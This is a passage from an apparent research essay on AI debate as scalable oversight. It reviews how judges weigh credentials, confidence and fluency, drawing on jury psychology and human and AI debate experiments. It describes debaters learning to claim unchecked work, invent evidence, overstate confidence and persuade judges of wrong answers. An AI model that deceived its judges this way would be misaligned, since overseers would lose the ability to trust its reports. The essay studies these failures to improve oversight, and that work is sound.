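A sign can start out informative and stop being so because judges rely on it. Take the claim "I have checked this calculation." Suppose that before training, a model says this mostly when it has checked, so that the claim comes from the right side in 80% of debates and from the wrong side in 20%. A judge who trusts it is behaving sensibly. But if the claim helps to win votes, training makes it more frequent, and when one model plays both parts, a habit learned on the right side carries over to the wrong one. The right side starts near the ceiling and has little room to rise, while the wrong side has plenty. With invented figures, the change might go like this:

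| | Right side says it | Wrong side says it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence the claim justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Partway through | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Later | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |

The judge may not notice that the claim has become worthless. Someone who learned to trust it when it deserved 80% trust will keep giving it that much and rewarding it. The same would happen with credentials if judges favoured them, and AI judges probably would. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that language models moved further towards an answer when the person endorsing it had a higher stated rank, whether the answer was right or wrong.

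When both experts are AI, a sign of expertise is useful only if it is harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. Either debater can say "I have checked" just as easily, but a calculation that survives an opponent's attack should be harder to produce for the side whose answer is wrong. Concessions fall somewhere in between, because a debater can learn to concede trivial points to look fair.

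A judge who learns that a debater invented evidence should lose some confidence in that debater's answer, even if both sides cite evidence equally often. Suppose Alice cites a clause of the building code, and Bob shows that no such clause exists. A debater with the wrong answer has more need to invent a clause, because the right answer often has a real one to support it. If judges catch the right side inventing evidence in 5% of debates and the wrong side in 15%, the ratio is one third, and confidence in Alice should fall from 50% to 25%. It shouldn't fall to zero, because a model trained to win may also add false citations to a correct answer.

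When a human expert fabricates evidence, the judge also learns something about that expert's character. But if Alice and Bob are copies of the same model and Alice invents clauses, Bob probably would too in her place, so the judge should put less trust in the unchecked statements of both. Alice's fabrication helps Bob's case only because a debater is more likely to invent evidence when it has no real evidence.

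### How sure the debaters say they are

A model's stated confidence might be a better sign of expertise than a credential, since the model could have some sense of how likely it is to be right. Prasad and Nguyen measured something close to this in 60 three-round debates on six policy motions among ten leading models of the time. After each speech, every model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own chance of winning. Since one side has to lose, the two debaters' bets should add up to about 100 if their expectations are realistic.

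The average bet rose from 72.9 after the opening speeches to 83.3 by the end, even though each model had by then read the case against it. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were above 75. When models debated copies of themselves and knew the opponent was equally capable, their average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. Telling them their chance of winning was exactly 50% lowered the average opening bet to 50.0, but the average still rose to 57.1. Bets that the opponent could see followed much the same pattern as private ones. Asking the models to consider explicitly why the opponent could win reduced the rise the most, to about three points.

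Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study of American college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average. But the students' estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with about 8 for the models' opening bets against other models. Because the models are nearly always confident, a judge can learn little from their confidence about which one is right.

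These bets were about winning, and a policy motion has no correct answer to check them against. A debater might realistically expect to win with a false claim. Better evidence about confidence in being right comes from experiments in which several AI agents answer a question with a known answer, read one another's reasoning and revise, with no judge to persuade. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and correctness before the agents communicated was between 0.02 and 0.17, depending on the model. One model reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 on hard arithmetic problems but got 14.4% of them right. For two of the three models, all the copies in a team gave the same confidence more than half the time, in which case a judge could not use confidence to choose between them.

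*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.10 between confidence and correctness after a round of discussion. Answers given with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, compared with only about 58% for answers given with confidence of 0.9 or more. Two different models may also use the confidence scale differently. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), one model was on average much less confident than the other, even on questions that it alone had answered correctly.

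Training can make confidence more informative if the reward depends on whether the model is right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a logarithmic reward that does this. In its simplest form, a model that states a probability $c$ of being right receives $\log c$ if it is right and $\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time then does best on average by saying 60%. But this training requires questions with known answers, and it conflicts with a reward for winning the debate. If Alice and Bob both reported honestly, Alice might say 90% and Bob 10%, and the judge would side with Alice. If Bob is rewarded for winning the judge's vote, he has an incentive to overstate his confidence.

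### When a sign regains value

Polling different models should give the judge more independent opinions, but they may not be fully independent. When the philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts' opinions as independent unless we have reason to think otherwise, Goldman replied that people who work in one field have usually been influenced by the same sources. This applies even more strongly to language models.

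*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

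Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If $k$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\phi$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be debatable. Agreement among different models is still evidence, since 90.9% is odds of ten to one, but it is much weaker evidence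 than the number of models suggests.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why with a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

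A sizeable drop in the correlation between two models' errors can leave most of their shared error in place. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Both would accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, 9.8% if the correlation were 0.36, and 8.2% if it were 0.26. In tests that read the models' judgments from their internal activity, mixing model families lowered the correlation by this amount, and the rate of shared error fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activity, the rate of shared error didn't fall.

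Unequal access to tools can also give a claim some weight. If the debate system confirms that Alice could run a structural simulation and Bob could not, "I have run the full calculation" could be true only if Alice says it. The judge must still trust her about the result unless the system also displays the output. Unequal access also makes a false claim harder to expose, because Bob can't challenge a simulation he can't examine. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments with articles hidden from the judge, both debaters had the article, so either could answer a misleading quotation by quoting the next sentence.

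A debater's freely chosen position is a useful sign, even if the other debater had no choice. In one setup that Kenton and colleagues tested, one debater defended the answer the model itself would give, and the other had to argue the opposite. Since the model's own answers were mostly right, a judge who knows which debater had the choice can start out well over 50% confident in that debater's answer. This doesn't work if both debaters are copies of the same model and both choose, because they will usually pick the same answer, and when they don't, the same model has chosen both sides.

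Freedom to change sides can also be informative, because a debater with a fixed position can never show that the other side's argument convinced it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI advisers who disagreed look for the source of their disagreement and switch answers if persuaded. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the advisers had to keep their positions. However, the researchers assume that the advisers are honestly trying to find the right answer, and they consider only cases in which at least one adviser starts with it. If training rewarded advisers for persuading each other, a refusal to switch would soon be as uninformative as any other rewarded sign.

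### Does ignoring credentials waste information about ability?

A judge who knows that Alice is a leading model and Bob a much weaker one might reasonably want to use that knowledge, but whether it helps depends on how the debaters got their positions. If a coin toss assigned them, the stronger model argues for the wrong answer half the time, and does so more skillfully than the weaker model would. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger models tended to win more debates, but on questions without hidden text, the advantage of having the right answer didn't clearly grow with the debaters' strength. So when positions are assigned, a judge who knows that Alice is the stronger model should be a little less impressed by how well she argues, and more impressed if Bob argues about as well.

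Alice's greater ability is evidence for her answer when the debaters are different models that chose their own answers. Suppose Alice is right on 90% of two-answer questions of this kind and Bob on 80%. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, Alice alone is right on 18% of all questions and Bob alone on 8%, so Alice is right in 69% of their disagreements. Her record is stronger evidence if they tend to make the same errors. For example, if Alice alone is right on 12% of questions and Bob alone on 2%, she is right in 86% of disagreements. The share of questions that only Alice gets right is always ten points higher than the share that only Bob gets right, because that is the difference in their overall accuracy. Those ten points make up a larger part of the disagreements when disagreements are rarer.

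This calculation needs accuracy figures on the same kind of question, from a source other than the debaters. A general reputation for ability is a poor substitute. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate on code and logic problems helped when the critic was measurably better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones on those problems and the judge checked the critic's claims. Three of the five model pairings met both conditions. In the other two, judges did far less of their own checking once a critic joined, and debate did not help.

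A judge who has a suitable record of the debaters' past performance should use it to set the starting odds. If those odds put Alice at 69%, her opening claim that she is the more accurate model should not change them.

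## What do lay people go by when human experts disagree?

Psychologists have studied how people choose between rival experts mostly by looking at juries, which often face this choice. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 American civil trials, 86% of which included expert testimony. In 57% of these trials, experts from the same general field testified on opposing sides.

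### Credentials and technical language

Cooper and colleagues showed 54 mock jurors from around Princeton, New Jersey, a one-hour video of a civil trial. The plaintiff said that exposure at work to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. One professor testified for him and another for the company.

The researchers varied the credentials and language of the plaintiff's expert. In some versions he had degrees from prestigious universities, 45 published articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. In others his degrees came from obscure institutions and he had published far less. He spoke either plainly, mentioning "diseases of the immune system", or technically, mentioning "lymphoid atrophy in both spleen and thymus". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed equivalent information. The company's expert always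 had top credentials and spoke technically.

After the video, each juror voted and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness.

| Plaintiff's expert | Votes for the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, top credentials | 11 of 12 | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 10 of 16 | 49% |
| Plain language, top credentials | 9 of 14 | 53% |
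| Plain language, modest credentials | 10 of 12 | 70% |

Stronger credentials nearly doubled the jurors' estimates when the expert spoke technically, but made no significant difference when he spoke plainly. In that case, the expert with modest credentials did slightly better.

Cooper and colleagues explain this with the theory that people judge a message by its arguments if they are both motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on shortcuts. They cite an earlier experiment about a proposal for new university exams. People the exams would affect judged the proposal by the quality of its arguments, while others were swayed by whether it came from a national commission or a high-school class. Jurors presumably want to get the verdict right, but they may be unable to follow the arguments in technical testimony.

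The experiment was small. Cooper and colleagues report that verdicts differed highly significantly between the two technical versions, but a recalculation from the votes (11 of 12 against 10 of 16) suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. The jurors' probability estimates are better evidence. The jurors also saw no cross-examination and didn't deliberate. Hans, a law professor at Cornell, proposes letting real jurors take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial. Judges in AI debates usually have the whole exchange in writing, which should make them less dependent on shortcuts than someone who hears an unfamiliar technical term once.

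Technical language persuaded people only when the expert had top credentials, in which case it raised the average estimate from 53% to 96%. When the expert had modest credentials, the estimate was lower for technical language than for plain language, though this difference may be due to chance. Perhaps jargon impresses people mainly when they already believe the speaker is eminent.

The top row of the table also shows that jurors don't necessarily split evenly when the experts have equal credentials. Both experts in that version were eminent and technical, yet 11 of 12 jurors chose the same side. Something other than credentials must have swayed them, possibly sympathy for a sick man or the order in which the experts spoke. Similarly, if two AI debaters both claim to be engineers, neither ought to gain an advantage from the claim, but a judge who has stopped following the arguments may still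 strongly favor one side for a reason unrelated to the truth.

Jurors describe a more balanced process. Ivković and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and found that they considered both the expert and the content of the testimony. This is some evidence against the idea that jurors ignore what experts say. But interviews reveal only the influences that people notice and are willing to admit, and few jurors would say that they believed a professor because they couldn't understand him.

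### Confidence, before and after a mistake

People also tend to believe a confident witness over a hesitant one, at least until the confident one makes a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested what happens after the mistake. They studied eyewitnesses, but jurors have much the same difficulty with experts, who also know something the jurors can't observe.

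*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study in which 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The main witness was either certain or unsure, and either did or didn't make an error about when a campus thief left the victim's room, placing it an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when an unsure prosecution witness made the error as when a certain one made none.

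The second experiment was closer to a debate. A confident witness and an unsure one gave 103 participants conflicting accounts of a car accident, and at first participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure witness more credible.

This is a sensible way to reason about people. A witness who is certain and wrong about one thing may well be certain and wrong about another, whereas a witness who admits to being unsure has warned listeners of a possible error. Psychologists call the match between confidence and accuracy "calibration". In related experiments with two opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that people cared whether a witness had been justified in believing their own testimony, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained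 whom people believed.

But listeners can only take calibration into account if they find out about the errors. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) varied how easily people could do so. Participants estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, and better estimates improved their chances of winning $100. They then got advice from a fictional adviser who, they were told, had seen the whole body. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level that averaged either 95% or 30%, and the advice was either right for all five photographs or wrong for all five. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely.

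Some of the 377 participants in the main experiment learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been. These participants moved further towards accurate advisers (0.82) than inaccurate ones (0.53), and the adviser's confidence did not significantly affect how far they moved. They gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

Other participants never learned the answers. They moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers and 60% towards unconfident ones, and it made no difference whether the advice was right. Yet they rated the confident advisers only slightly more credible, at 3.54 against 3.20 on a five-point scale. If jurors are similar, interviews with them will understate how much the experts' confidence influenced them.

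A third group could pay to find out how accurate the advice was. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% paid at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Refusing may have been reasonable, since the information cost one lottery ticket and people could earn at most two per photograph. But confidence discouraged people from checking even though confident advisers were just as likely to be wrong as unconfident ones.

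Judges in an AI debate are often like the participants who never learned the answers, because on hard questions there may be nobody who can tell them afterwards whether they were right. A debate can still reveal errors, since each debater has a reason to expose the other's. This works best when the judge can see that the alleged error is real. Judges may have only the opponent's word for it, whereas Tenney's participants learned as a fact that the witnesses had been wrong.

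### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1970 an actor lectured a group of American medical educators for an hour on game theory and the education of physicians. He was introduced as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and he took questions for half an hour after the lecture. The researchers Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had prepared the lecture by filling a popular article on game theory with contradictions, false inferences and invented terms, according to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of research on the episode. The audience rated the lecture highly, as did two other groups who watched a recording. Nine people said they had read Fox's publications, according to *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014).

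Naftulin and colleagues concluded in 1973 that the lecture had given its listeners an illusion of having learned something. Their evidence was weak. They had no comparison group, their questionnaire allowed only yes-or-no answers, and they didn't measure learning.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original recording to several groups of students. The students again rated Fox highly, even when the researchers cut the introduction that presented him as a world expert, so his delivery was enough to earn high ratings without the credential. But when asked directly whether they had learned anything, most students said no. Kurtz overstates this result by writing that "almost all" said no. Strømsø looked more closely at the results and found that about 30% thought they had learned something.

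In earlier follow-up experiments, Ware and Reed Williams used new lectures by the same actor, varying how much relevant material they covered and how expressively he delivered them. When he was expressive, students rated him equally well however little he covered. Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed two of these studies and found that the results depended on whether students had an incentive to learn. When they did, an expressive delivery raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, and their ratings of his knowledge depended on how much he covered. When they didn't, his expressiveness affected every rating more than the content did.

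The Dr. Fox lecture is weaker evidence of gullibility than its fame suggests. Most people could tell, when asked, that they had enjoyed a lecture without learning from it, and an incentive made them pay more attention to content. A judge trying to reach the right verdict should therefore do better than the 1970 audience. But Cooper's mock jurors were also trying to reach the right verdict, and effort doesn't much help someone who can't understand the testimony. In the 2014 replication, the students who had studied game theory recognised that the lecture was meaningless, though they still found Fox entertaining.

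### Talking like an expert and doing the work

Fox's talk could not have fooled a game theorist, but the sociologist Harry Collins has studied people whose talk can fool specialists. Collins spent decades among physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, and learned to discuss their work fluently without doing it. He calls this ability "interactional expertise", and contrasts it with "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work, such as building a detector or analysing its data.

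Collins and his colleagues test for the difference with an imitation game similar to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to, and tries to work out which is which.

In one series, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges with normal vision rarely picked them out. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, so they know how such people talk. When people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges usually caught them, because people with normal vision have spent little time hearing colour-blind people describe their experience. People without perfect pitch also failed when they pretended to have it.

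Collins then took the test himself. In 2006 he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered a set of technical questions, and nine other researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

These tests show that a written conversation may not reveal whether somebody can do the work, even to a judge who can do it. This is less worrying if the judge only wants good answers. Collins's answers were good, and he regards interactional expertise as real knowledge that allows a manager to run a technical project or a scientist to review work in a neighbouring specialty. It is more worrying when somebody claims to have carried out a calculation, because a fluent speaker can describe the procedure convincingly without having followed it.

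A non-expert judge is in a worse position than the physicists who judged Collins. They could at least have detected someone like Fox, because they knew which questions to ask and how to recognize a correct answer. A layperson may not be able to tell Fox, Collins and a working physicist apart.

### How American courts screen experts

American courts leave only part of this problem to jurors. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that federal trial judges must check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. Experts need more than suitable qualifications. The judge also considers whether the expert's method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results, and whether other scientists in the field accept it.

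A later case, *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), concerned PCBs, the same chemicals as in Cooper's fictional trial. An electrician blamed them for his lung cancer, and his experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses. The trial judge excluded their testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision, saying that a court need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's assertion. In AI debate terms, the court may refuse bare testimony and require an argument.

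One objection is that trial judges are usually novices too. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part from *Daubert*, worried that the decision would require judges to become amateur scientists. A judge who has to decide whether mice are a good model for human lung cancer faces much the same difficulty as the jury.

Trial judges can hold hearings, take time over written submissions and appoint their own experts. They also see many cases, and some questions about method recur. Someone who has learned why a study needs a control group can look for one in a study of a drug, a chemical or a training programme. Learning this is easier than learning pharmacology and toxicology.

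Judges don't seem to apply even these general tests well. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Margaret Kovera describes an experiment that she and Bradley McAuliff published in 2000. Judges read about a psychologist who wanted to testify in a sexual harassment case about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. In some versions the study was sound. In others it lacked a control group, mixed up two possible causes, or let the experimenter's expectations influence the results. The flaws did not affect whether the judges would admit the testimony. Screening by method may still keep out some bad experts, but only if the person screening can recognise a bad method.

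### Which findings carry over to AI debaters?

The experiments on confidence apply most easily to AI debate. Tenney's 48 students read transcripts, and Sah's participants saw only a line of text on a screen from an adviser with no name, face or reputation. An AI debater that writes "I am 95% sure" gives its judge almost the same information, so there is little reason to expect the judge to be less impressed than those participants were.

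If one human witness is exposed as certain and wrong about a side issue, it makes sense to trust the other witness more, since they may be more careful. This doesn't hold when both debaters are copies of one model.

Cooper's findings on credentials depend more on the courtroom. The jurors could reasonably assume that the expert's degrees and publications were real, because witnesses testify under oath, opposing lawyers can look up their qualifications, and an expert caught lying could face prosecution and lose future work. An AI debater faces none of these risks. But the jurors turned to credentials because they couldn't follow the testimony, and judges in AI debates often won't be able to follow the arguments either. If they don't believe the debater's credentials, they may rely on something else, such as the reputation of the company that built it. Jargon may also be less persuasive in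 AI debates, because in Cooper's trial it helped only the expert with top credentials.

The Dr. Fox lecture applies least well to AI debate. Its success depended on an actor's voice, gestures and timing, and most such debates are in writing. Fox also had no opponent, so nobody pointed out his contradictions.

Collins's imitation games, which were conducted in writing, suggest that fluency is a much poorer sign of knowledge in a language model than in a person. Collins could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist only after more than thirty years among such physicists, so a person's fluency, if it satisfies specialists, is good evidence of long acquaintance with a field. A language model learns to write fluently about nearly every field at once, and it writes just as fluently when its answer is wrong.

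## Do AI debates lead non-expert judges to the right answer?

The trial that Cooper's mock jurors watched had no correct verdict, so the experiment showed what swayed them but not whether they were right. Researchers who study AI debate use questions with known answers and count how often judges side with the debater who defends the correct answer. A judge who guesses will be right half the time.

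### Early experiments

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked judges questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for right or wrong answers in up to 500 characters, adding one to three short extracts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The 194 judges, recruited online, could look at any part of the story but had only 90 seconds to decide. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts, and some saw the story, extracts and arguments.

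The extracts made judges more accurate but the arguments did not, and judges did best with extracts and no arguments. Judges who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no difference. A quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

In an earlier experiment, the writers had worked separately, so nobody pointed out the mistakes in a misleading argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about equally well with or without the debate.

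### Judges who could not read the story

Michael and colleagues set no 90-second limit, but their judges saw only the parts of the stories that the debaters quoted. The researchers wanted the most skilled debaters they could get, so they recruited most of them from New York University's debate team. They also ran a version in which GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried the same task with stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen drafts of each speech, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Twenty-one trained judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. People who saw only a question and its two possible answers were right 60% of the time.

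| Debaters and judges | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (2023) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges (2024) | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, AI judge (2024) | 76% | 54% |

GPT-4's debates in 2023 were no better than its consultancies at leading judges to the right answer, probably because it argued badly. It quoted less than half as much new material as the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. When it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

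More persuasive speakers seem to make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found this pattern with AI judges and a range of AI speakers. In debate, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, whereas in consultancy a better liar had no opponent to contradict it. The researchers caution that the models' training had already inclined them towards honesty, so a more deceptive model might not follow the same pattern.

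The researchers also read the transcripts that led to wrong verdicts. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge didn't get the consultant to reveal the crucial passage it was hiding. If no contrary evidence appears in a consultancy, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is withholding it. Judges also made avoidable mistakes. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in the 2023 human debates came after a single round, before either side could reply to the other.

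### How much do verified quotes explain?

Both experiments gave judges quotes they could be sure came from the story. In the 2024 experiment, software compared any words a debater marked as a quotation with the story, then labelled them verified if they matched exactly and unverified if they didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. But a verified quote may not support the debater's claim, and the next sentence in the story may change its meaning.

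These quotes explain much of the judges' success. In a survey of 16 of the 2024 judges, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes. Khan and colleagues also removed parts of the debates, though only with AI judges. Without the quotes, these judges were less accurate than in full debates. They were more accurate when they saw only the quotes, because the debaters' own prose mostly helped the side with the wrong answer. Similarly, people in the 2022 study did best with extracts alone.

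Consultants had the same quoting tool, but their judges did worse. In 2023, human consultants quoted 402 characters of new material per round, more than the 362 that the two debaters quoted together. Debate seems to work better because someone who wants the opposite verdict chooses half of the quotes. Michael and colleagues suggest that unquoted claims are also more reliable when an opponent has not disputed them.

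Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a whole story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who had never seen the real one couldn't tell. But much of a language model's knowledge comes from its training and has no single source to quote. In the balcony debate, a judge could use a quote tool to confirm that the builder's drawing contains the note about each square metre, but not to settle how far a concrete slab shares its load sideways.

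### Judges who lack the skill

The story experiments tested judges who lacked information rather than skill. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran experiments with AI models as both debaters and judges, and included questions with no hidden text. Debate again beat consultancy, but the researchers call consultancy an easy baseline. Debate did not make judges significantly more accurate than answering alone without the article, which the researchers would have found more impressive. When there was no hidden text, debate offered little benefit over answering alone, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Elasky and Nakasako found that debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy when weaker AI models judged code and reasoning puzzles.

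*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to test non-expert judges. Five people who couldn't program saw a short computer function, an input, and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. They could question the AI debaters and use a search engine. In two small pilots, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies.

The numbers are too small to show that debate made judges less accurate, but they do show that the consultants rarely fooled anyone, which is why the researchers dropped the project. On easy questions, GPT-4-Turbo argued badly for wrong answers. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading the judge, and sometimes switched sides. On harder questions, the models also made mistakes when defending the right answer. The researchers don't count this as evidence against debate, because debate is meant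 to protect judges from persuasive liars and the researchers hadn't managed to get models to lie persuasively.

The judges' comments are rare evidence of how novices handle a bluff. One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". For the text "Hello world" it returns 0, but a consultant had to defend the answer 1. The consultant told the judge that the function applied an "abstract evaluative condition" to the essence of a sentence's beginning and ignored the letters. The judge had asked several times for a concrete justification, and took words such as "metaphorically" and "abstract" as a sign that there was none.

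Another judge, working on harder code, believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The consultant was right, but one defending a wrong answer could also have given the same evidence each time.

The search engine didn't help much. Some judges searched for the name of a variable, not realising that a programmer can give a variable almost any name. They had access to plenty of reliable information about programming but didn't know enough to look for the right part.

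### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views, unlike an obscure science fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim or one acted as a consultant, with reference sources to cite in both cases. Judges answered before and after three rounds, in which they could ask questions.

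Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges and sceptics each gained about seven points from debate. The study's summary reports an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but that figure is the gap between their final accuracy in debate (71.1%) and in consultancy (55.9%). Much of the gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant wrongly contradicted judges who had started with the right answer, mainstream judges gave it up 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics.

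Carro and colleagues chose ten subjects on which people have weaker opinions, including exascale computers, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false belief. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate in which each side gave three speeches of up to 100 words, and chose again.

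Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate alone. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. In the debates, people who began with a false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more often than right. Those who began with a true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%.

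An accuracy of 57.6% is not very high. If 92 people had guessed, their score would have been at least that far from 50% about one time in six. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Including other participants, who read debates and answered again before discussing them in groups, gives firmer evidence. Accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, and guessing would very rarely produce a final score that high.

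The advantage of debate is clearest in how people changed their minds. The following counts are calculated from the percentages published in the two studies.

| Subject and method | Verdicts | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 448 | 74 | 43 |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 448 | 79 | 85 |
| Science and technology, debate | 92 | 19 | 4 |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 80 | 16 | 18 |

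Consultants changed many people's answers, but moved them away from the truth about as often as towards it. In both studies, people who changed their answer after a debate were more likely to have moved towards the truth. The COVID-19 figures are less certain than they look, because all 896 verdicts came from the same 68 people.

### How far judges can trust their own confidence

Hearing only one side makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In the science and technology experiment, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy, in which judges hear one side, while accuracy slipped. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%, and accuracy also rose.

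Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate judges scored 0.231, only a little better than that, and consultancy judges scored 0.335. The 2023 story experiment had a similar result with a different scoring rule, which also penalized judges for extra rounds. Its average consultancy judge would have scored better by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start and stopping there.

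Judges are more often right when they are highly confident after a debate. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where judges had no verified quotes, keeping only verdicts that met the same threshold raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left barely a quarter of the verdicts.

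### Votes and discussions

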